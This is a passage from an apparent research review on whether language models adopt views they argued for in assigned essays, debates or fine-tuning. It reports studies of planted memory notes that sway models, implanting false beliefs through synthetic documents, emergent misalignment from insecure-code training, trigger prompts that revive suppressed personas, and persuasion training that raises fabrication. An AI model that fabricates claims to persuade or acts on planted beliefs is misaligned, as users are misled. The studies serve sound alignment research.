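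where ∅ means an empty context. In a new conversation the context is empty again and the weights are the same, so the probabilities are exactly what they were before the essay. The model hasn't forgotten the essay or recovered from it, because the essay was never part of this calculation.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. If it answers 3 in 70% of fresh conversations and 4 in the other 30%, a user may see a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday. Researchers therefore have to compare many answers and check that the company hasn't replaced the model or changed its hidden instructions between the two measurements.

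This makes "attitude" an awkward word for what the essay experiments measured. Even if people construct their attitudes when asked, a person who has written an essay can remember it later. A language model's closest thing to a stored attitude is the answers it gives in a fresh context, and writing the essay doesn't change those. It is more accurate to say that GPT-4o's stated evaluation of Putin was different in conversations that contained an essay about him.

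Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish a model from an *instance* of it, the model together with one particular context. They let models reason about a case for a while, then made several copies of the conversation and questioned each one separately. The models' estimates changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so Smolin and Wilder think it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to the instance instead of the model. In these terms, the instance that wrote the essay may have changed its view of Putin while GPT-4o did not.

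### What a saved note can carry over

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) suggests that very little text is needed to carry a view into a new conversation. Wang and Koch measured eight models' usual ratings of 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. Then, in a new request, they falsely told each model that it had previously given a different rating. A note saved by a commercial memory feature would reach the model in much the same way, though the experiment didn't use one.

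When the prompt attributed the planted rating to GPT-4o itself, the model gave that rating a higher probability than its usual one in 91% of trials. This fell to 44% when the prompt attributed the same rating to the user, and to 17% when it attributed the rating to another AI. The note contained only the rating and a claim about whose it was, with no reasons. In a smaller test, Wang and Koch found that much of the effect depended on the word "your". GPT-4o adopted the planted rating in 81% of trials with the word and in 13% without it.

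Newer models were much less suggestible. GPT-5.4 adopted a planted rating labelled as its own in 12% of trials, and the highest rate among the five newer models was 42%. The adopted views also weren't very durable. When a follow-up request repeated the note but argued for the model's usual rating, most models returned to that rating in more than half of the trials where they had adopted the planted one.

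*Who Flips?* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Seven models read arguments against their own answers, and all of them changed their answers more often when the prompt said that they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points. The effect may be smaller because these models had an argument to respond to in both conditions, whereas the models in Wang and Koch's experiment had little besides the label.

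If these results apply to real memory features, the wording of a product's notes could matter a lot. Suppose the note "Wrote an essay in favour of higher fees at the user's request" were shortened to "Thinks higher fees are justified". The assigned position would then be recorded as an opinion, and a model, particularly an older one, might repeat it.

### Ratings, open answers and choices

Rating scales make it easy to compare conditions, but the wording of the question affects the answer. Wang and Koch reworded a sample of their dilemmas twice. Depending on the model, the most likely rating was the same under all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of dilemmas. The rewordings hardly changed how the dilemmas ranked, so they seem to have shifted the ratings only slightly. But the effect that the essay experiments are meant to detect is about as small.

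The answer format can also affect a model's rating. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin in words and in numbers sometimes differed by a full point, which is more than the average effect of writing a freely chosen pro-Putin essay. Researchers can account for this by asking the same question before and after the model writes its essay, and by repeating the comparison with several wordings and formats.

Open-ended answers reveal reasons and qualifications that a numerical rating leaves out, but a person or another model has to interpret them. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) lists hedging, over-justification and sudden shifts of position as dissonance-like behaviours that a model might show when prompts contradict each other. Hedging is weak evidence of a conflict because companies also train models to hedge on contested topics. A model may also reuse words from its essay in a later answer, which a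 scorer could mistake for agreement.

Geng and colleagues also measured what models do. They gave models a task and a set of software tools, where the choice of tool implied a view. For example, a model that had expressed support for veganism might have to choose a restaurant. A changed choice is harder to explain as the model repeating phrases from earlier in the conversation. But a model can choose a vegan restaurant because it is nearby or seems likely to please the user. Geng and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge which view each action expressed, which adds another source of error.

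### Answer probabilities and internal activity

A model computes a probability for every possible rating before it gives one. Suppose it gives 3 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1, and after an essay these become 0.6 and 0.4. Its most likely answer is still 3, but its average answer has risen from 3.1 to 3.4. Researchers can therefore use the probabilities to detect small shifts without repeating the conversation hundreds of times. Some companies don't disclose these probabilities, so Wang and Koch had to estimate them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking each question 20 times.

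These probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they aren't necessarily what a model really believes. In 2024 Manuel Mondal and colleagues asked models about uncertain outcomes and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the same outcomes when continuing a text. The "stated answers" and "revealed beliefs", as the researchers called them, often differed. A single prompt therefore gives an incomplete picture, but the finding doesn't show that either measure is the true one.

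In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested whether the probabilities help explain which answers change. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims and state their confidence. Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own rating. A new prompt included the model's earlier rating and reasoning, and attributed the contradicting claim to a source, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The prompt also described supporting evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

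For the two models whose probabilities they could read, Qi and Lerman calculated a gap between stated and internal confidence:

$$\text{gap} = C - (1 - H)$$

*C* is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. *H* measures how spread out its probabilities are across the seven ratings, from 0 when one rating has all the probability to 1 when all seven are equally likely. A model that states a confidence of 0.9 while *H* is 0.4 has a gap of 0.9 − (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so it sounds surer than its probabilities suggest. Larger gaps correlated with larger changes of view in Qwen3.5-9B (*r* = 0.18) but not in Llama 3.3 70B (*r* = 0.04). In Llama, the change in *H* correlated with changes of view (*r* = 0.19). Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 4% of the variation, so neither the gap nor the change in *H* would be much use for predicting whether a model will change its answer.

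Qi and Lerman also report that the models were nearly immune to persuasion on clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals damage DNA. That finding depends partly on how they scored persuasion. They rated the source's authority and the strength of the evidence from 1 to 4, multiplied the two ratings, and divided each change of view by the product. A model that moved four points when both ratings were 4 would score 4/16, or 0.25, and the paper counts averages of up to 0.26 as near zero. The undivided change in scale points would be easier to interpret.

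One experiment, presented as a study of cognitive dissonance, is close in design to counter-attitudinal advocacy, since each model wrote the claim that it later had to evaluate. But the prompt always attributed the claim to someone else. Comparing these prompts with ones that named the model as the author would have tested whether authorship matters.

Other researchers train a classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing text. They typically give the model many statements they know to be true or false, record the activity, and train the probe to tell from the activity which statements are true. They can then check whether the activity during a new answer looks more like that for true statements or false ones.

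Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?*, studied cases where a probe and the model's answer disagree. They called this mismatch "cognitive dissonance", but they did not mean the discomfort Festinger described. They found that probes often did better because they were better calibrated when the model was uncertain, so a disagreement that looks like lying may not mean the model knew the truth and said something else.

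Probes are harder to use for attitudes than for facts. There is no agreed correct answer to whether Putin is a good leader, so a researcher would have to train the probe on favourable and unfavourable statements about leaders. After the model writes a favourable essay, the probe might detect the essay, which is still in the context, and the researcher could mistake this for a change of view.

Every measure has weaknesses, so researchers should check whether several agree. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, which player is secretly the werewolf in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. Some prompts asked for a probability or a rating, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of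 the prompts and used it to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

This suggests a good test for the essay experiments. If an essay praising Putin raises a model's rating of him but has no effect on its bets, forecasts or choices, the model is probably echoing the essay. If its bets, forecasts and choices shift with the rating, it is more reasonable to say the instance has changed its view. However, Smolin and Wilder's questions all had correct answers, and a model's evaluations of politicians may be less coherent than its estimates of kidney disease.

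### Changes after a debate or a long text

Geng and colleagues applied three of these measures to the same conversations. They paired models from different companies and had each pair debate moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. Each model answered the same questions before and after the debate.

| After a debate | Stated position changed | Average movement away from first answer (0 to 100) | Choice of action changed |
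|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 | 17.8% |

Which models seem stable depends on whether an experiment measures stated positions or actions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position less than half as often as GPT-5, but the two changed their actions about equally often. Measuring only stated positions could have made Claude seem more stable than GPT-5.

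Reading had smaller effects. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. In a follow-up test on a few of the texts, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed its answer about 90% of the time after reading conservative texts, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences, though the results for progressive texts were more erratic. This suggests that the general slant of a long text can change a model's answers even without the specific arguments, as context carry-over would predict.

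These results don't isolate self-persuasion, because each model saw an opponent's arguments as well as making its own. Geng and colleagues also chose questions on which the models tended to disagree, so each model may have mostly defended the answer it started with. If so, the changes in the table came from its opponent's arguments, despite its own.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers when nobody has argued anything. The 0-to-100 measure counts movement away from the first answer's side as positive, so a model whose first answer was extreme partly by chance will seem persuaded when its second answer is more typical. Asking a control group the same questions twice, with unrelated text in between, would address both problems. Geng and colleagues took their second measurements straight after the debates, so their results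 don't show how long the changes last.

### Answers a model recognises as its own

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) includes a condition where models answered again with no new information. Each model chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then answered the same question again. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer hidden.

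GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when it was asked again without seeing its first answer or any advice, and 0.7% of the time when it could see its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard, so 35.2% isn't a typical rate, but it shows how much apparent change can come from just asking again.

The researchers studied Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, in most detail. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer. Copying can't fully explain this, because in an easy task about even numbers, Gemma changed its answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its first answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer.

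Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. They conclude that Gemma is driven to be consistent with itself.

The new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to give its answer little weight. A simpler explanation may be that Gemma treated its own earlier answer as decent evidence and the other model's as poor evidence. Stating the same accuracy for both would distinguish between the two explanations.

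Even so, the result suggests that an essay labelled as the model's own might move its ratings further than a pasted one. This finding about latitudes may not extend to assigned essays, because an earlier answer to a factual question is some evidence of the correct answer, while an essay written on request is much weaker evidence of what the model would otherwise say.

### A design that separates the explanations

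An experiment with eight conditions could test these possibilities together by varying who wrote the essay, whether the writer had a choice, and whether the model gives its rating in the same conversation or a fresh one. The researcher would first ask the model for ratings of higher tuition fees in fresh conversations, using several wordings, to establish its usual answer.

The model then writes essays for and against higher fees. Half the requests offer a choice and half give an order. The prompts are equally long and polite, and they name the assigned side equally often. The researcher then pastes each essay into another conversation, with a note that a student called Anna wrote it, either freely or under orders. The essays are identical in both conditions, so their quality can't explain any difference.

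A model given exactly the same input computes the same probabilities, whether or not it generated the text. Authorship can therefore matter only through what the conversation contains, such as whether the essay appears as the model's own reply. If the model writes out reasoning before the essay and that reasoning stays in the context, the researcher should remove it or include it in Anna's version as well.

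The outcome is the gap between the average rating after essays for higher fees and the average after essays against them. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that context carry-over alone produces a gap of 1 point and that each other explanation adds half a point where it applies.

| Explanation | Model wrote, free | Model wrote, ordered | Anna wrote, free | Anna wrote, ordered | Fresh context, all four versions |
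|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context carry-over alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Giving the user the wanted answer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Consistency with its own words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Discounting essays written to order | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dissonance, self-perception or imitation of either | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the model is trying to please the user, ordering the essay should widen the gap, because an order is a stronger hint about what the user wants to hear. If the model discounts essays written to order, as people discount paid praise, choice should matter as much for Anna's essays as for its own. Lehr and colleagues' interpretation requires the pattern in the last row, where choice matters only for the model's own essays.

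The model's usual ratings help separate the theories in that row. If the model normally rates higher fees 3 out of 9, dissonance theory predicts that choice will strengthen the effect of essays for higher fees, which conflict with its usual answer, but not of essays against them. Self-perception theory can predict that choice will strengthen the effect of both kinds of essay. Imitation of published experiments is harder to rule out because it can produce either pattern. A researcher could make imitation less likely by putting the essay inside a task that doesn't resemble a psychology study, such as drafting speeches for a client.

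All the explanations predict no gap in a fresh context, so those four conditions can't distinguish between them. They are still worth running, because a gap there would mean that a memory feature was on or that the company had changed the model partway through. The researcher could also add a fresh context containing a one-line note about the essay. If Wang and Koch's results carry over, a note that calls the essay's conclusion the model's own view should move the rating more than one that calls it Anna's, particularly in older models.

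## Whether training a model to argue assigned sides changes its later views

Starting a new conversation restores a model's earlier answers only if its weights have stayed the same, and training changes the weights. Suppose a company trains a debating model on thousands of speeches, each written for an assigned side, and every speech about tuition fees happens to favour raising them. If the model rated higher fees 3 out of 9 before training and afterwards rates them 5 in a new conversation with no assigned side, learning to argue the assigned side has changed its stated evaluation.

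No published experiment seems to have trained a model to argue assigned sides and then measured its views. Several come close, but they either train the model on the kind of answer they later test or measure only the model's effect on an audience. Better clues come from research on what else changes when a model learns to assert false facts, write insecure code or play a character.

### Political and persuasive training

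*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes RightWingGPT, a model fine-tuned on about 32,000 pieces of text, including right-leaning answers to political questions. It moved to the right on four political tests. But it had learned to give right-wing answers as its own, and the tests called for the same kind of answer. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), the training examples are even closer to the test, since both require the model to agree or disagree with a political statement. For a model trained on assigned essays to shift on such tests, it would have to go from arguing a position to endorsing it.

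*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) comes closer to testing this. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless persuasive writing, then raised other subjects, including abortion, without asking for persuasion. The model still often took a definite stance for or against a claim and tried to persuade the user. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also adopted the positions it had argued in training.

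A model that starts taking sides can appear to have changed its views when it has only stopped declining to answer. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), one model was trained to favour coastal teams and another to favour southern teams. Both models' political answers changed in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction, although the researchers had expected each to drift towards its region's politics. One possible explanation in the paper is that the original model denied having personal beliefs, and the training taught it to express opinions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found, across 2,693 test results, that fine-tuning and prompt wording each affected a model's political score, and that the effect of one depended on the other.

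Research on debate training has had a different aim. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves and found that judges then answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how much a model's texts changed readers' attitudes and found that fine-tuning on persuasive material increased that change (*d* = 0.30). Neither result shows what the trained model would say if asked for its own view.

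### How a performance can become a default

During fine-tuning, a program adjusts the weights so that each training response becomes more probable after its prompt. A model gives every candidate word a score *s* and converts the scores into probabilities. For the word *y* that actually comes next in the training text, the upward push on its score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial s_y} = 1 - p(y)$$

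The push is 0.05 if the model already gave the word a probability of 0.95, and 0.8 if it gave the word a probability of 0.2. Training therefore changes a model most on text to which it gave a low probability.

Suppose a model is trained on a response that begins by saying that tuition fees should rise. If the prompt is "Write about tuition fees", the model might have been unlikely to write this, and training could make it more likely by shifting what the model says about fees in general. If the prompt is "Argue for higher fees", the model would probably have written something similar anyway, so training would change its position on fees very little and mostly affect other things, such as the style of the speech.

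A model trained to argue a side when instructed may also favour that side without the instruction. If every training speech about fees follows an instruction to support higher fees, the examples are equally consistent with a model that favours them only when told to and one that always does. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on these speeches can also change its answers to questions that contain no instruction.

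*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an example of such a spread in GPT-4.1, which was trained to write whole stories in which one human character asks for advice and another, knowledgeable one gives it. In later conversations, the assistant took on traits of the characters, although it had only written them as fiction during training.

Training may change a model's behaviour more than what it internally represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes of internal activity to compare several kinds of training. Fine-tuning on a character produced fluent performances but little change in which statements the model represented as true. A more thorough method changed more, especially in the larger model. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used that method in *Open Character Training* (2025) to train three models on 11 personas, partly with text in which the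 model reflects on itself, and found broad changes in the models' preferences. By analogy, training a model only on speeches for higher fees might teach it to argue the position well with little effect on what it represents as true. Training it to reflect in its own voice on why fees should rise would be more likely to change its stated view.

### How deeply false facts take hold

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how far training can get a model to do more than repeat a claim. They used *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, in which one model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and another model learns from them. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts for each of 24 claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to a law of gravity that contradicts basic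 physics.

One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. To see whether the claim affected answers that didn't mention it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually applied the claims they had learned, except the most absurd ones. They mostly kept to these claims even when the prompt warned that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. A model that had only read a claim in its prompt also used it in practical tasks, but often gave it up under pressure. Even a probe built to detect implanted falsehoods couldn't distinguish the most plausible claims from true statements.

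A change in the weights can therefore affect a model's beliefs much more deeply than context carry-over. But an assigned speech differs from these documents because it follows an instruction and openly argues one side of a question. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested something closer to a conditional belief. Each training document followed a tag stating the fact that the document assumed, so the model learned to treat a claim as true when it appeared in the tag. This worked better than putting the claim in the original model's prompt, but the model abandoned the belief under push-back more easily than one learned from ordinary synthetic documents. The amount of training data may partly explain this difference, since the tagged training used only 200 to 500 documents per fact and the ordinary training used 10,000.

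Slocum and colleagues also tested only factual claims, and they list normative beliefs as an open problem. A speech for higher fees contains both factual and normative claims, so the model might start repeating a false statistic about applications while still rating the policy 3. There is weak evidence of a similar split in the tournament debaters, whose factual beliefs shifted more clearly than their donations.

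### Insecure code and the same code for teaching

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

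They also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that broad misalignment did not arise after this training, or after training on secure code. The insecure code was the same with both sets of messages, so the request must have affected what the models learned from it. This is the best evidence that an assignment in the prompt can limit the effect of training on the assigned text.

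This limit is weaker than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version seven times with different random seeds. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the same questions appeared in a message about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that message. GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching data, reached only 0.3% with the classroom message, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

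Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when prompted to format its answer as Python code. A model trained to debate could likewise give its old rating of tuition fees on a plain survey question and a different one when the question mentions a debating society.

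Training on code can even change a model's moral ratings. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave models a questionnaire about moral concerns such as harm, fairness and respect for authority. After training on insecure code, most models' lower ratings rose towards the top of the scale, so their ratings differed less from one concern to another. This looks more like a reduced ability to distinguish between the concerns than a new moral outlook. A study of assigned advocacy could mistake such a change for persuasion if it counted any shift in ratings as a change of view.

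### Instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour

The teaching version suggests that researchers might limit the spread of bad behaviour by adding a prompt that explains it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that line was absent, but still often used capitals.

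Tan and colleagues then added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and all three caused much less of it. One of the datasets contained no harmful content, only answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. On the insecure-code data, a similarly worded control prompt that didn't mention the faulty code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the behaviour is less surprising to the model when the prompt already calls for it, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

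In one experiment from a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Most of the training prompts that asked for a mean or harassing reply made the trained model less toxic and slightly more persuasive. The experiment measured how toxic and persuasive the replies were, but not the model's views on the topics.

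In general, the more a prompt drew out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it suppressed that behaviour afterwards. This is encouraging for assigned advocacy, because current models readily follow instructions like "argue for higher fees". But the wording can matter a great deal. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model to agree with users who were always right, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" prevented flattery much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Early results also suggested that this protection weakens with longer training.

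Behaviour suppressed by inoculation can return when the training prompt is used again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to identify as Hitler, and inoculated it by including the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training prompt. When later prompts left out that line, most of the inoculated copies never or almost never gave Hitler's name as their own, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the line was included, the inoculated copies gave his name nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produced.

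The source of the training text also matters. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions after a prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them. A model trained on its own speeches for an assigned side may therefore change less than one trained on speeches written by others.

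*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) extended these tests using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses. Adding instructions to the test questions brought back some misalignment in models inoculated with a learned marker, but barely affected models inoculated with ordinary prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests extra training that teaches a model to give its normal answers even when the old prompt returns. This suits insecure code better than advocacy, because a debating model should still argue for higher fees when someone assigns it that side, and a problem arises only if it favours them when nobody has.

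### Where the likeness to outside justification stops

In the older dissonance experiments, people usually changed their views less when they had a good outside reason to argue against them, such as generous pay or an order. The request for teaching examples resembles such a reason. Dubiński and colleagues report that Betley's team explained the harmless result this way, since an assistant that supplies faulty code for a class need not have bad intentions. Under Bem's self-perception theory, an essay written to order likewise need not reflect the writer's views.

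The evil-assistant prompt doesn't fit this comparison, because it gives no outside reason for writing insecure code and attributes the code to the assistant's character. If an experimenter told a student that she had defended higher fees because she was the kind of person who loves them, Bem's theory would predict more attitude change, but the equivalent sentence reduces the spread in models. A prompt seems to reduce the spread when it makes the response predictable, even if it doesn't excuse it.

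The two effects also work at different times. Payment changes how a person understands something she has just done, while a training prompt affects thousands of small weight updates and researchers remove it before testing the model. The human result is also less certain than the comparison requires, because the 2024 replication found no effect of choice.

### Training to win an audience

A company would probably reward a debating model for winning as well as train it on finished speeches. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the pressure to win in sales, elections and social media. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote pairs of messages about a given product, candidate or news event. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the messages in each pair, and each model then learned from the one most of them preferred. In one version, the model also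 learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage that it flagged before training and after the version with audience comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
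| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. El and Zou's abstract correctly reports the largest rise as 188.6%, but this was an increase from under 2% of posts to under 5%. The gains in persuasion were also small, but they appeared with human as well as simulated audiences. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

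*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found much larger effects with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. After 100 training steps against a listener who was hard to convince, models made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one. They also fabricated more in settings they hadn't trained on, such as showing a house to a buyer.

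Neither paper's experiments included questions about the models' own views afterwards. The election task is still informative because its 1,024 training candidates came from a database of people running for Congress and presumably included both main parties. Such training needn't push a model towards either party, but it can teach a habit of arguing that serves any side. If such a model later overstated the case for higher fees, the cause could be that habit rather than a change in its view of fees.

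### One side or both

Training on one side of each question pushes a model most strongly toward a position. Training on both sides should remove the overall push, but the model may then switch between positions rather than settle on a moderate one, as a student who debates both sides might. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French, it later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Similarly, a model trained on equal numbers of speeches for and against higher fees might sometimes rate the policy 7 and sometimes 3, so that its average is 5 even though it seldom gives that rating.

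Balance also depends on which speeches include an instruction. When Tan and colleagues added the line about speaking Spanish only to the Spanish answers, the model later spoke French. So a model trained on equal numbers of speeches for and against higher fees might learn to oppose higher fees if only the speeches in favor include an instruction.

Rewards can also upset the balance. Suppose a company assigns sides evenly in 1,000 debates about fees and trains only on the winning speeches. If the judge prefers the case for higher fees in 700 of them, the training set contains 700 speeches for and 300 against. The model could then pick up the judge's preference without any self-persuasion. El and Zou avoided this problem because their competing messages promoted the same candidate or product, whereas speeches in a debate argue for opposite positions.

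*The Political Preferences of LLMs* also describes a DepolarizingGPT, which ended closer to the political centre after training on answers that tried to combine left and right perspectives. Each of those answers was itself moderate, so the result doesn't show whether a model would end up near the centre after being trained to argue each extreme.

### An experiment on assigned speeches

An experiment on training could assign sides at random, as a debate tournament does. Researchers would choose perhaps 60 questions that don't all divide along the same political lines and toss a coin to pick a side on each. They would train one copy of a model on speeches for the chosen sides and a second copy on speeches for the opposite sides, with every prompt naming the side to argue. Two more copies would train on the same two sets of speeches, but with prompts that name only the topic. A fifth would train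 on equal numbers of speeches for and against on every question.

After training, the researchers would ask all the copies for their views in fresh contexts, with no assigned side. The main measure would be the gap between the views of the copy that argued for a policy and the copy that argued against it, averaged over the questions. If training makes both copies more opinionated or flattens their ratings, most of that change cancels out. The questions should come in two forms, one plain and one that resembles the training prompts without assigning a side, such as "This is for a debating society. What do you think of higher tuition fees?"

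| What the model has learned | Gap on plain questions | Gap on questions that resemble training |
|---|---|---|
| To argue well when told to | None | None |
| A view tied to cues from training | Little or none | Clear |
| A view it states by default | Clear | Clear |

The evidence from insecure code and inoculation suggests that copies that saw the assignments would match the second row, and copies that saw only the topic would match the third. The researchers would need to train several copies of each kind, because Dubiński and colleagues found that models with identical training data could behave very differently. One prompt brought out the Hitler persona in 90% of answers from some copies and in none from others. Repeating a question to a single copy wouldn't reveal this variation.

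If a gap appeared, the tests Slocum and colleagues used could show how deep it went. The researchers could ask for a draft university budget without mentioning the debate over fees, or have another model argue against the new view for several turns. They should score factual claims from the speeches separately from ratings of the policy. For the copy trained on both sides, they should report the whole distribution of answers as well as the average.

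## What assigned advocacy does to AI debaters and essay writers

Language models argue assigned positions in debates as well as in essays. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models answer a question and take turns arguing, and then a person or a weaker model judges which has won. A judge who couldn't work out the answer alone may still notice when one side can't defend its claims against criticism. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training models to win debates should teach them to argue truthfully.

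In the original debate game, each model states its own answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the answers instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned answers and also swapped them between the debaters, so that the more eloquent model wouldn't always argue for the same answer.

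### Why debaters don't have to believe their side

The judge sees only the question and the speeches, so a debater's own view can affect the verdict only by changing its speeches. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, one arguing for a true statement about science or technology and the other for a false one. The copies share the same weights, so at least one had to argue for a statement the model wouldn't normally favour. Human judges still picked the true statement 57.6% of the time after the debate, up from 41.3% before it. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one statement unopposed.

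Guessing would have given 50%, so 57.6% is a modest result. Weaker models improved less reliably as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate doesn't significantly outperform asking a weak judge model directly unless the debaters have information that the judge lacks. These results leave open how useful debate is, but it doesn't seem to require sincere debaters.

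Whether an AI debater has an opponent may matter more than whether it believes what it argues. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had models argue unopposed for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. When people didn't learn the correct answers, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

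Self-persuasion could still do harm when someone uses a debater for more than its speeches. A developer might ask it afterwards for its own view, rely on its stated confidence, let it decide whether to concede, or have it judge the debate in the same context. Self-persuasion could also distort the verdict if believing a case helps a model argue it.

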